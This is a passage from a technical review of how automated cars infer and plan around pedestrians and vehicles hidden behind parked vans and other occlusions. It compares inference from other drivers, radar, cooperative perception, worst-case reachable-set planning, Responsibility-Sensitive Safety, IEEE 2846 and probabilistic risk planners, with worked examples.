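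*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the grid maps that cars use to record occupied space. Five people drove towards a crossing in a simulator a total of 1,440 times, and in half of the runs a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The software learned from a fifth of the data how drivers' speed and braking varied with what was in front of them. It then filled in the area hidden from a second car following in the next lane. Its maps matched the true scene much better than those of a standard method, with an average error score of 0.17 against 1.09. But the standard method was easy to beat because it had no information about the hidden area.

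The researchers also used 346 clips of real traffic. For these, the software assumed that a pedestrian was in the hidden area and estimated where. The table shows the probability it gave to the pedestrian's true position, which was 0.064 before it took the driver's behaviour into account.

| Driver's behaviour | Probability given to the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
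| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car raised the figure fourfold, but a slowing car hardly changed it. When the car kept moving fast, the software nearly ruled out the place where the pedestrian really was. Afolabi and colleagues point out that their data included few such cases. Even so, the result shows that it is dangerous to treat a passing car as proof that the road is clear.

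### Combining several drivers

*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to several drivers at once, using recordings of a real junction without traffic lights. A driver at constant speed could be on an open road or in a stream of traffic, so the neural network produces several possible maps for each driver, each with a probability. It then combines the maps in a way that can distinguish conflicting evidence from no evidence.

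In one scene, four visible drivers had stopped for a car that the automated car could not see, and the software correctly marked the hidden area as occupied. In another, a waiting driver began to turn left, and the software marked the space ahead of that driver as free.

| Share of hidden cells judged correctly | Occupied cells | Free cells | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, adapted to several drivers | 83% | 68% | 68% |
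| New method | 66% | 72% | 72% |

The new method did better overall because most cells are free. It was worse at finding occupied cells, although missing a hidden road user is the more dangerous error. Itkina and colleagues attribute the older methods' advantage on occupied cells partly to their tendency to mark hidden areas as occupied.

A second stopped car is further evidence of a hidden person only if its driver stopped independently of the first. In the crossing example, an independent stop would raise the probability from 27% to about 87%. If the second car stopped only because the first was in its way, the probability would still be 27%. Software that treats every car in a queue as independent evidence will greatly overestimate the probability.

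Vision-language models can make the same kind of inference without a formula. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a car ahead on a motorway brakes for no visible reason. Before training, the model recommended keeping the same speed. After training, it inferred a hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down.

An automated car can infer a hidden person from other road users' behaviour only if one of them is reacting to that person. An empty parked van has no driver to react to a child in front of it, so the automated car would need to see someone else react, such as an oncoming driver who slows down.

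### Echoes, sounds and reflections

Radar can detect a person hidden behind a parked car, because its waves can pass through the gap beneath the car, partly by bouncing off the road, and reflect off the person's legs. The echo is weak and hard to separate from those of wheels and kerbs. Because radar measures speed, it may detect a child running towards the road but miss one standing still. Someone may therefore be behind the car even if the radar detects nothing.

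Microphones can pick up the tyre or engine noise of a vehicle around a corner, though walls reflect sound and make its direction hard to judge. They are little use for detecting pedestrians or slow electric cars. A shop window may reflect someone behind a van, and a low sun may cast their shadow onto the road. These clues depend on the street and the weather, so a car cannot count on them.

Even a brief warning helps. If radar picked up the child half a second before she stepped out 10 m ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a 0.3-second delay would have another 7 m to brake. It would hit her at about 13 km/h instead of 38 km/h.

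### Asking the vehicle that blocks the view

The vehicle that hides a pedestrian often has a good view of her. In *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had cars request that view. In their system, an ordinary detector lists the objects in the camera image, and software turns the list into short descriptions. A vision-language model then picks out the objects that create a blind spot that matters for what the car is about to do. For example, a car going straight can ignore a blind spot two lanes to its left.

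If a blind spot matters, the software compares the image with the positions that connected vehicles broadcast to identify which one is blocking the view. It then queries that vehicle about what is in the hidden direction. The reply includes an object's name, its distance (close, medium or far) and its movement.

The researchers recorded traffic with two connected cars and tested four models on the recordings. Experienced drivers had marked which objects created important blind spots.

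| Model | Blocking objects found | False-alarm rate | Successful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3 | 83% | 2% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 63% | 8% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3% | 4% | 33% |

In one staged scene, a pedestrian walked in front of a black car that a red car was about to pass. The red car's software identified the black car as the obstruction and sent a query about it, and the black car's software replied that a pedestrian was crossing.

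The system is far too slow for traffic. GPT-4o and Claude-3 took 12 to 15 seconds on average just to find the important blind spots, and a car at 50 km/h travels at least 165 m in that time. Ma and colleagues therefore ran everything on recordings. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might be faster, but to be useful in traffic, a model would have to respond in a fraction of a second.

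Asking only when necessary uses very little radio capacity. Ma and colleagues estimate an average of 40 bits per second, compared with up to about 100,000 for continuously sharing a list of detected objects and billions for raw sensor data. But a shared list needs no language model, arrives immediately and can give the pedestrian's position in metres. If the radio network can carry it, the list is the better choice when a child may step out within a second.

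The blocking vehicle must also be connected and switched on, and its sensors must cover the hidden area. A parked delivery van usually meets none of these conditions. The method works better in queues and at junctions, where the blocking vehicle is in use.

### When a covert hazard becomes overt

The type of place and other drivers' behaviour only change the probability that someone is there. At 27%, the person on the crossing is still a covert hazard, because the car doesn't know where she is or whether she exists. Echoes or messages can make the hazard overt if they show that a particular person is there and keep showing where she is and how she is moving.

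A single message from another car that someone is hidden is less useful than repeated updates. Once the messages stop, the hazard becomes covert again, as it does when the car itself loses sight of a child behind a van. A message that the space is empty covers only what the other car could see at the time. That car may have had a blind spot, and someone may have entered the space since.

The message could also be wrong. An error in either car's estimated position could put the pedestrian in the wrong lane, and a faulty or malicious sender could report a pedestrian who isn't there. Checking the message against the automated car's own radar would help with both problems, but only when the radar detects something.

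### Using learned judgements only to add caution

The main objection to learned judgements is that they may miss unusual cases, and nobody can certify that they won't. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of hidden people, engineers would need about 300 test scenes without a single miss, and another 300 for each type of place where the model might behave differently. The test portion of PotentialRiskQA has about 78 clips, and the models made many mistakes on them.

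One reply is to allow the model only to lower the car's speed. Engineers set a fixed speed limit for passing areas the car cannot see into, such as 30 km/h beside parked vans. The car then drives at this limit or the speed the model suggests, whichever is lower. Outside a school, the model might lower the speed to 20 km/h, which cuts the stopping distance from about 7.5 m to 4 m. If the model fails to recognise the school, the car passes at 30 km/h, as it would without the model. The safety argument then depends on the fixed limit and on a check that the model can never raise the speed above this limit.

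This answers the objection only if the rule is strict enough by itself. If it allowed 50 km/h past every van, the car would depend on the model to protect the child, and any miss could put them in danger. People will also want to relax the rule once the model seems to work well, because a car that slows at every van is annoying. Relaxing it because the model seems to work would mean relying on the model to remove caution after all.

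Another drawback of this arrangement is that the car cannot use inferences or reports that the way is clear. Itkina and colleagues' software can infer that a space is free, and Ma and colleagues' cars can report that no traffic is coming, but a car waiting to turn left would have to ignore both. It could still use its memory of what it has seen, because ruling out a hidden vehicle that way relies on stated limits on movement, not on a learned judgement.

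The remaining drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 1 parked van in 1,000 hides someone who is about to step out, and that a model flags 80% of those vans and 5% of the rest, roughly GPT-4o's rates in the blind-spot test. In 1,000 vans it would raise about 50 false alarms and catch 0.8 real cases, or more than 60 false alarms for each real one. If each alarm slows the car from 30 to 20 km/h for 30 m, it adds 1.8 seconds, a small total delay of about a minute and a half per 1,000 vans. A model that flags every van would add half an hour and be no better than a lower speed limit.

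Besides causing delay, a false alarm may surprise the driver behind, who sees no reason for the car to slow, especially if the alarm comes late and the car brakes hard. Engineers who receive complaints may also raise the threshold for an alarm, and the model would then miss more people who really are hidden.

The 5% is a guess, because the hazard datasets contain few empty streets. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the true rate could be much higher for some models. They scored each answer on whether the scene supported the risks it named, with 1 as the best score. When the prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to look for early clues before naming a risk, its score fell from 0.18 to 0.04. Training raised it to 0.26, which still leaves many unsupported warnings. These were also clips in which something dangerous was about to happen.

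## Planning for the worst that is reasonably foreseeable

Engineers who set a fixed speed for passing parked vans need a reason to choose 30 km/h over 20 or 40. One way to choose the speed is to plan for the worst case. The planner assumes that every unseen region holds a road user who will move in whatever way is worst for the car, within stated limits such as a top speed. The car then has to stay out of every place that person could reach. The planner doesn't need to estimate how likely it is that anyone is there.

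### Everywhere a hidden person could be

The reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time under those limits. Suppose a pedestrian may be standing just out of sight at the van's corner and moves no faster than 2 m/s. She could be anywhere within 1 m of the corner after half a second, and within 2 m after a second. The planner compares this growing area with the space the car would fill at the same moments. If the two never overlap, nobody who keeps to the limit can be in the car's way. If they overlap, the planner tries a lower speed or a different path.

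Orzechowski and colleagues applied this idea to hidden vehicles, and at three simulated junctions their car avoided every collision without slowing traffic too much. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extended it to hidden pedestrians and stationary obstacles. The software finds the points where the edge of the car's view crosses a lane, cycle path or pavement, and places a phantom road user at each point where one could affect the car. A phantom vehicle may start at any speed up to 120% of the speed limit, and a phantom pedestrian at up to 2 m/s in any direction.

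The software then predicts each phantom's movement with several simple models, for example one that limits only acceleration and one that limits only speed. Each model deliberately overestimates the area the phantom could reach, so the software can keep only the part the areas share. The planner searches for a path that avoids this overlap for every phantom and normally ends with the car stationary. If it finds none, the car can follow the last path that passed the check, which already ends in a stop.

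Under the default limits, a hidden pedestrian restricts the car more than one standing in full view. The standing pedestrian can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², so she covers at most half a metre in the first second. The software cannot measure a hidden pedestrian's speed, so it has to allow for one already walking at 2 m/s.

### What the guarantee covers

Koschi and Althoff aim for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident. It can still be in one, because another driver can always run into the back of it. The car is safe only from behaviour allowed by their specification, which they derive from physical limits and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

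The guarantee also depends on the car detecting everyone within its field of view, and on a map that includes every place where people may emerge. The map matters most for the parked van, because Koschi and Althoff confine pedestrians to pavements and crossings unless the software's user adds other areas. By default, the "provably safe" speed therefore takes no account of a child in the road in front of the van.

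Researchers tested blocked views in a simulation of a junction in Munich, where the software created three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles. The simulated map had lanes for vehicles and bicycles but none for pedestrians. They also ran the prediction software in a BMW on four drives along a 17 km route near Munich. It handled more than 200,000 phantoms and took about 10 milliseconds per update, fast enough for real traffic.

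On those drives, though, the software treated the car's view as a fixed rectangle with no gaps behind parked vehicles. The researchers also calculated the car's paths afterwards, because the authorities had not yet approved the planner to drive. Neither test shows how the method performs beside a van that may hide a pedestrian.

### How fast the car may pass the van

The worst case at the van can be worked out by hand. Let w be the sideways distance from the point where the pedestrian comes into view to the strip of road that the car will cover. At speed u, she reaches that strip after time T = w/u. The car's speed v, delay t and deceleration a are the same as in the stopping-distance formula.

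The car can stop in time if she appears at least v·t + v²/(2a) ahead. If she appears within v·T, the car can carry on, because its front will have passed her before she reaches the strip. She is in danger if she appears between these two distances, where the car can neither stop in time nor get past her.

Take w = 1 m, u = 2 m/s, t = 0.3 s and a = 7 m/s². A car travelling at 50 km/h can get past her if she appears less than 7 m ahead and can stop if she appears more than 18 m ahead. Anywhere in between, it may hit her. The danger zone disappears when v·T is at least v·t + v²/(2a), and dividing by v gives

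v ≤ 2a(T − t)

The table shows the highest speed that meets this condition, with the same delay and braking throughout.

| Pedestrian's speed | w = 1 m | w = 2 m | w = 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 18 km/h | 52 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 2 m/s (walking fast) | 10 km/h | 35 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 4 m/s (a child running) | none | 10 km/h | 23 km/h |

With w = 1 m, the running child reaches the car's path in a quarter of a second, before the brakes have begun to work, so no speed is safe.

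The formula covers only impacts with the front of the car. A pedestrian could still walk into its side, and no speed limit can prevent that, since a slower car takes longer to pass her. The formula also assumes that she walks straight across, and that the car correctly carries on without braking when she appears very close. Not braking would be hard to defend if she then moved faster than expected.

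With a pedestrian at 2 m/s, moving the car one metre further from the van raises the limit from 10 to 35 km/h, while halving the delay raises it only to 18 km/h. If the sensor is in the middle of the roof of a car 1.8 m wide and passes 1.5 m from the van, the side of the car is 0.6 m from the van. The pedestrian covers that distance during the delay, so the limit falls to zero. Where the oncoming lane is clear, the planner should move the car away from the van as well as slow it down.

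### When the worst case forbids driving

The pedestrian's assumed speed determines the result, and somebody has to choose it. In an overview of its work on this question, the engineering association IEEE (2022) lists measured pedestrian speeds of up to 12.4 m/s, roughly the top speed of a champion sprinter. A pedestrian at that speed covers 3.7 m during the car's 0.3 s delay. A car that allowed for this could not pass within 3.7 m of a parked van at any speed, so it could not use most streets with parked cars.

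The planner must also assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, because otherwise no view would be long enough to cross a lane safely. Suppose a car needs five seconds to cross a lane and can see 70 m along it. It is safe from any hidden vehicle travelling at up to 50 km/h, but one at 70 km/h would arrive after 3.6 seconds.

Less extreme assumptions can still make the car too cautious to be useful. At 10 km/h, driving past 200 m of parked cars takes 72 seconds, against 14 seconds at 50 km/h. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that worst-case methods treat every phantom as certain to exist, and that a car may freeze in places where it has to accept some risk to get through. Their method weights phantoms by risk. In simulation, it cut collisions to as little as a sixth of the number that occurred when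 the car made no allowance for hidden road users, but the car took 1.48 times as long to cross a junction.

How engineers apply the worst case also matters. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 50 km/h as its view shrank from 50 m to 15 m. One version planned as if the hidden road were empty, and could not stop for a stationary vehicle beyond the crest. A second version used the same planner but added a separate worst-case check that could override it. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not anything was there. When the road was clear, it accelerated quickly until the check overrode the planner again. Their contingency planner, which includes the worst case in the plan itself, slowed the car earlier and smoothly.

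### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), then at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that driving becomes impossible if drivers have to allow for the extreme worst case. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas that software can check. Each formula assumes limits on what other road users may do.

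The simplest one gives the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

d = v₁·t + ½·c·t² + (v₁ + c·t)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear driver takes a time t to respond, may accelerate at up to c during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking the rear driver has to expect from the car in front. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

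If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, c = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is 23 m. If the rear driver had to allow for the car ahead stopping dead, the last term would vanish and the distance would rise to 35 m. When the cars are closer than d, the situation counts as dangerous and each driver must give a "proper response", which for the rear driver means braking. A driver who fails to give it is responsible for a crash that follows.

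For hidden road users, the paper uses the exposure time, which is the first moment when nothing blocks the view between the car and the road user. The ordinary rules apply from then on. Before then, the car must assume that any hidden position may hold a road user moving at any possible speed, unless this would make the situation unreasonable.

A situation can be unreasonable because of unreasonable speed. This can happen when two vehicles are hidden from each other and the situation is already dangerous by the exposure time. The test takes each vehicle's average speed, both along its route and across it, from the start of the danger to the exposure time. If any of these averages falls outside the limits for that place, the situation is unreasonable, and a driver was entitled to assume that it would not happen. The limits depend on the road layout and on who has priority. They also apply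 to the automated car, which must not drive unreasonably fast where others can't see it.

The other kind comes from improper behaviour. For example, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The driver behind is entitled to assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If the following car hits the stationary vehicle, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find nobody clearly responsible, because the driver who made the mistake was not involved in the crash.

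They also list a child hidden behind a parked car among their examples, but give it one sentence, which says the car can assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in. In terms of the van formula, u is zero, T has no upper bound, and the car may pass at 50 km/h. This is the opposite of Koschi and Althoff's approach. Under RSS, a car on a residential street has to allow for a visible pedestrian standing on the road to move about half a metre, but not for a hidden one to step out.

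The RSS definitions don't require this. A regulator could set the maximum sideways speed assumed for a hidden pedestrian at 2 m/s beside parked vans. By the same reasoning, the car would then be limited to about 10 km/h when it passes a metre from the point where she would appear. RSS is therefore compatible with almost any degree of caution, and the choice of limits matters more than the formulas.

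Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions can occur if everyone follows the rules. Their proof for hidden road users covers only cases in which another road user blocks the view, although in their first example a building or fence blocks it. The proof is also little reassurance about a five-year-old, who can't be expected to follow such rules.

### The assumptions in IEEE 2846

In April 2022, IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that developers must consider about other road users. These assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard applies to whatever safety model a developer uses, including RSS and set-based prediction.

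IEEE's overview, written shortly before publication, describes seven scenarios. One is a junction where a tree, building, bend, hill or other vehicle temporarily hides other road users. For hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, the overview gives a sample list of limits on acceleration, braking and changes of direction, written as symbols without numbers. The list has no limit on speed, even though speed decides the result beside the van and the list for visibly crossing pedestrians includes such a limit.

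None of the seven scenarios involves a van parked between junctions, but a developer can extend them to cover it, because IEEE presents them as building blocks and not as a complete list. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and road users, and IEEE's working group lists it as awaiting publication. The working group's guide, IEEE 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to find values for the limits in a given setting, update them as a scene develops and check that they are suitable. The standard does not cover errors in perception or guarantee that a car is safe overall.

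### Who sets the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. In January 2022, IEEE knew of only two such values in regulation. Both concern braking, and neither applies to a pedestrian behind a van. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and German rules let a car assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

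That leaves the choice of values largely to the developer. Koschi and Althoff describe their defaults as suggestions that users can adjust. But a developer has a commercial interest in low values, since they let the car drive faster. Reducing the assumed pedestrian speed from 2 to 1.5 m/s raises the car's permitted speed at w = 1 m from 10 to 18 km/h, and the car still has a mathematical guarantee. Outsiders can judge that guarantee only if the developer publishes the values it chose.

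### Children who run

The default limit of 2 m/s is roughly the speed at which people change from walking to running. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, checked this limit against recordings of 11 pedestrians, and their predictions contained every position the pedestrians reached. But they used only pedestrians who walked, so the result doesn't show that the limit holds for children who run. IEEE lists measured speeds of up to 4.0 m/s for people jogging in a laboratory and 4.6 m/s for someone crossing a junction against the rules.

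On the drives near Munich, the software recorded speeds above 2 m/s for 5.8% of the 15,650 pedestrians it detected, and accelerations above the limit for 6.9%. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of the violations, across all types of road user, to measurement errors or gaps in the map, but acknowledge that some people did break the limits. The drives did not focus on children, so the rate near a school could be much higher.

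IEEE's overview implies that an experienced driver would not expect a pedestrian to jump into the road at a moment's notice. This may be fair for most adults on a pavement, but it is hard to defend for young children. Brockmann and Unger's figures show that running suddenly into the road is a common cause of serious crashes with children under six. The rate of this behaviour can be measured, so it is reasonably foreseeable under IEEE's definition.

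The better argument for leaving running children out is that including them would bring traffic to a near standstill on narrow streets. That may justify a lower limit on the assumed pedestrian speed, but it doesn't show that children are unlikely to run. Developers should say whether they chose their limit to keep traffic moving or because they expect children not to run. They could also use different limits in different places, for instance 4 m/s outside a school and 2 m/s on a road where children seldom walk.

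### When someone breaks the limits

Both approaches allow for people who break the assumptions. Koschi and Althoff's software raises the assumed speed limit for a road user as soon as it measures a higher speed, and drops a traffic rule that someone has broken. As CommonRoad's *SPOT* page on the software explains, this enlarges the area that the person could occupy and leaves the car less room to drive. For a child playing at the roadside, Koschi, Pek and colleagues suggest dropping the rules that keep pedestrians off the carriageway before the child breaks them.

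These adjustments work only for people the car can see. The software cannot measure anything about a hidden child who is already running, so the limit stays at 2 m/s until she appears. RSS has the same weakness. If an assumption proves false, the car must respond properly, by braking or swerving, from the exposure time, but by then it may be too close.

The consequences depend on how fast the car was going. Suppose the planner assumes 2 m/s and passes a van at 35 km/h with w = 2 m, as the table permits. A child who runs out at 4 m/s reaches the car's path in half a second, and the car can then hit her at about 30 km/h. If the car had passed with w = 1 m at the permitted 10 km/h, it would hit her at no more than 10 km/h. Both speeds satisfy the same guarantee, but the higher one puts her in far greater danger if the assumption is wrong. A developer who publishes the assumed limit should therefore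 also publish how hard the car could hit someone who exceeds it.

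## Planning by the probability that someone is there

A worst-case planner slows down as much for a van beside a blank wall as for one outside a school, unless engineers give it different limits for the two places. A planner can instead weigh each possible hidden road user by the chance that they exist and step out, and by the harm the car would do at the speed of impact.

### Expected harm

For a given path and speed, the expected harm is

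H = Σ pᵢ · sᵢ · h(vᵢ)

The sum covers all the phantom road users that the planner has placed in unseen regions. For road user i, pᵢ is the probability that somebody is there, and sᵢ is the probability that this person, if present, steps out too late for the car to avoid them. The impact speed is vᵢ, and h(vᵢ) is the harm at that speed, such as the chance of a serious injury. Slowing down reduces vᵢ, and it also reduces sᵢ because the car can stop in time for more of the people who step out.

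The planner can add a penalty for delay to H and choose the plan with the lowest total, or it can choose the fastest plan that keeps H below a fixed limit.

The figures in this example are invented, except the impact speeds, which come from the stopping-distance formula with a delay of 0.3 s and hard braking on a dry road. A street has 100 parked cars per kilometre, and somebody steps out from behind a parked car once in every 10 million passes. A 5 km trip passes 500 parked cars, so the chance of this happening on the trip is 1 in 20,000. But a fleet meets ten of these events per million kilometres, or two a day if it has 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day.

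Suppose nine of the ten people appear far enough ahead for the car to stop, and the tenth appears 10 m ahead. If the planner treats all parked cars alike, the sum reduces to one dangerous event per million kilometres multiplied by the harm.

| Speed | Impact speed | Chance of serious injury | Serious injuries per million km | Driving time per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 38 km/h | 30% | 0.3 | 20,000 hours |
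| 40 km/h | 20 km/h | 5% | 0.05 | 25,000 hours |
| 36 km/h | no impact | 0 | 0 | 27,800 hours |

The best speed depends on how the planner weighs injuries against delay. If it counts one serious injury as 30,000 hours of delay, the totals are 29,000 hours at 50 km/h, 26,500 at 40 and 27,800 at 36, so it chooses 40 km/h, the speed with the lowest total. It chooses 36 km/h if people step out ten times as often, and 50 km/h if they step out a tenth as often. A tenfold error in the base rate (how often people step out in places of a given kind) therefore changes the car's speed as much as moving to a different type of street.

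### Speed limits from a risk score

Park and colleagues use a score instead of a true probability. Their software assumes that one vehicle is hidden in each unbroken stretch of hidden lane from which it could reach the car's route. The vehicle may be anywhere in the stretch and have any constant speed up to a maximum, with every combination of position and speed equally likely. For each point on the car's route, the software counts how many of these combinations would bring the vehicle there within a short time. It then multiplies the result by the length of the stretch, because a longer stretch is more likely to hold a vehicle. It scores hidden pedestrians in the same way, assuming that they may be on the carriageway or the pavement and that they walk straight towards the car's route.

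The scores near a blind spot add up to a total r, which sets a speed limit there:

v = v_max − (v_max − v_min) · (r − c_min) / (c_max − c_min)

The limit falls linearly from v_max to v_min as r rises from c_min to c_max, and stays at v_min above that. Because v_min is above zero, the car keeps moving however high the score is. If engineers set c_min and both speeds to zero, the method behaves much like a worst-case planner.

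The researchers simulated five scenes 500 times each, with a hidden road user moving into conflict with the car. They compared their method with a car that made no allowance for hidden road users and with Koschi and Althoff's worst-case method.

| Scene | Collisions, no allowance | Collisions, risk score | Time, no allowance | Time, risk score | Time, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.0% | 14.2 s | 20.6 s | 31.5 s |
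| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 15.0 s | 16.8 s | 27.3 s |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 8.8 s | 13.0 s | 21.6 s |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 11.1 s | 17.4 s | 27.6 s |
| 5 | 24.0% | 10.0% | 12.6 s | 13.8 s | 30.3 s |

The worst-case method had no collisions, but the car froze in 70% of the runs in scene 1 and 98% of those in scene 5. The risk score added between 10% and 57% to travel time. The figure of 1.48 times in Park and colleagues' summary comes from scene 3, and scene 4 was slower still.

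A hidden road user was on the way in every run of scene 5, so the 10% collision rate there does not predict the rate on real streets. The researchers had no data on where hidden road users tend to be, so they treated every hidden position as equally likely. As a result, a stretch of pavement outside a school gets the same score as an equally long one beside a factory wall. They also drove a test vehicle in two of the scenes. It slowed down earlier than expert drivers did, which made the ride more comfortable but made the trip take longer.

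*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reuses this score to set speeds near blind spots.

### Risk fields

Van der Ploeg and colleagues build their risk field, which rates how undesirable each place is for the car, from a grid with cells 20 cm across. Each cell that could hold a hidden road user adds a bell-shaped hump to the field:

f(d) = a · e^(−d² / 2σ²)

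Here d is the distance from the cell, a is the height of the hump and σ sets its width. Visible road users and road markings add humps of their own. The software then smooths the field so that the planner can calculate the direction in which the risk falls. The planner chooses the steering and acceleration that give the lowest total of risk, control effort and distance from the car's goal over the next four seconds. Because humps add to this total but do not block the car, it can cross a low one if doing so gets it closer to its goal.

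In the simulations, the weight *a* was 110 for a possible hidden road user, 200 for road markings and 1,300 for visible road users. The researchers set these values by hand, used the same weight for hidden pedestrians and hidden vehicles, and left a version with probabilities to future work.

In one scene, a pedestrian walked slowly, at 0.84 m/s, out from between two parked cars. The car had already cut its speed by 65% when it first detected her, 6.5 m ahead. It stopped, let her cross and drove on. Without the hidden-area humps, the same car was still at its original speed when it detected her 5 m ahead, and it swerved past her with 0.3 m to spare. In another scene, with a motorcycle hidden behind a truck, the car crashed without the humps but not with them.

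The researchers do not give total journey times, but in the pedestrian scene the planner made the car stop completely for a few seconds. The scene was easy because the simulated car could not exceed 18 km/h and the pedestrian walked at exactly the highest speed the planner allowed for. It does not show how the planner would handle a running child on a street where cars drive at 50 km/h.

### Phantoms that behave differently

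A risk field treats a hidden area as a whole, whereas planners that use separate phantom road users can give each one its own type and behaviour. *Toward safer autonomous vehicles* (Trauth, Moller and Betz, 2023) describes one such planner, which generates many candidate paths and estimates the harm that each could do to a hidden pedestrian. Engineers set a maximum level of harm, and a separate threshold governs the car's speed in uncertain situations. In simulation, these estimates changed the car's driving considerably, especially in risky situations. The added travel time depends on the maximum harm that engineers allow.

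Moller and colleagues later gave different phantoms distinct behaviour profiles. The realism of these profiles depends on the judgement of the researchers, who wrote them. They report that the planner balanced safety with efficient traffic flow in simulation but still needs testing on real roads.

Andersson and Hellring estimate the risk without planning the car's path, so their method causes no delay until a planner uses its output. They use a map to find the places where a road user could emerge and put a phantom object at each one. The A* route-finding algorithm predicts each phantom's path, with an adjustment that makes its turns more realistic. The output is a grid that gives the probability that a phantom would reach each cell within a set time. This is only part of the risk estimate, because a phantom may be able to reach the car's path easily on a street where nobody ever steps out.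 The two students judged the results by eye on four real scenes and two synthetic ones, and found the predicted paths reasonable.

Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, estimate how likely a pedestrian is to emerge from each hidden area. They base the estimate on context, such as visible cars and pedestrians, and use it to control the car's speed. In simulated streets with randomly placed parked cars, their controller was safer and more comfortable than several others that imitated common driving styles. But the simulation determined how often pedestrians emerged, so the results do not show that the estimates would be accurate on a real street.

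### Probabilistic certificates

Wang, Burger and Stiller object that minimising the probability of a collision cannot guarantee safety. A probabilistic certificate partly answers this objection by guaranteeing that the probability of a collision stays below a stated tolerance, provided the model of other road users is correct.

In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of planning at a simulated junction where a parked truck hides pedestrians who are about to cross. They first simulated many drives from each combination of position and speed. The car held its speed and braked only if a pedestrian came into view. The safety probability Ψ for each combination is the share of its drives that went ten seconds without a collision. The researchers stored these values in a table.

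While driving, the car looks up Ψ and compares it with 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. The rule limits how fast Ψ may change:

(∂Ψ/∂v) · u + (∂Ψ/∂x) · v ≥ −η · (Ψ − (1 − ε))

Here x is the car's position, v its speed and u its acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The constant η sets how strongly the rule acts. The left side is the rate at which Ψ changes as the car moves and changes speed.

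Suppose ε is 5%, Ψ has fallen to 93% and η is 0.2 per second. The right side is then 0.004, so Ψ has to rise by at least 0.4 percentage points per second. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and Ψ falls by 0.01 for every metre it advances and by 0.03 for every extra m/s, the rule becomes −0.03u − 0.1 ≥ 0.004, so the car has to brake at about 3.5 m/s² or harder. Among the accelerations that satisfy the rule, the software picks the one closest to what the car would otherwise have chosen, which is quick to compute because the rule is linear in u. If the car starts within the tolerance and follows the rule at every step, the probability of staying safe never falls below 1 − ε.

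The table shows the results when the car started 120 m from the junction at 6 m/s and the tolerance was 5%. Each method had 50 runs.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Plans around reachable sets | 90% | 29.2 s |
| End-to-end model (TransFuser) | 70% | 19.1 s |
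| Holds its speed until it sees someone | 74% | 9.3 s |

The certificate was faster than every other method that met the tolerance, and about a quarter faster than braking at any risk. The planner with reachable sets should not have collided, but it did, which the researchers attribute to a slightly inaccurate model of the car's movement. With 50 runs per method, 98% means one collision and 96% means two, so the differences are too small to rank the top three on safety. Even 50 runs without a collision would be too few to show, with 95% confidence, that a method is safe at least 95% of the time, because that requires 59 runs without a collision.

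The probabilities depend on waiting times that the researchers chose. The first pedestrian typically appears within a few seconds and others follow about every six seconds, so the scenario is a busy crossing, with far more pedestrians than would usually step out from behind a parked van. A tolerance of 5% is fine for demonstrating the method, but it would allow one collision in twenty such crossings, and a real street would need a tolerance thousands of times smaller. Engineers would then have to simulate millions of drives for each position and speed, or find a more efficient way to estimate the probability of rare events.

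### Where the base rates could come from

None of these simulated planners used a measured rate at which people step out. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues point out that developers need this rate for the area where the car will drive before they can quantify the remaining risk.

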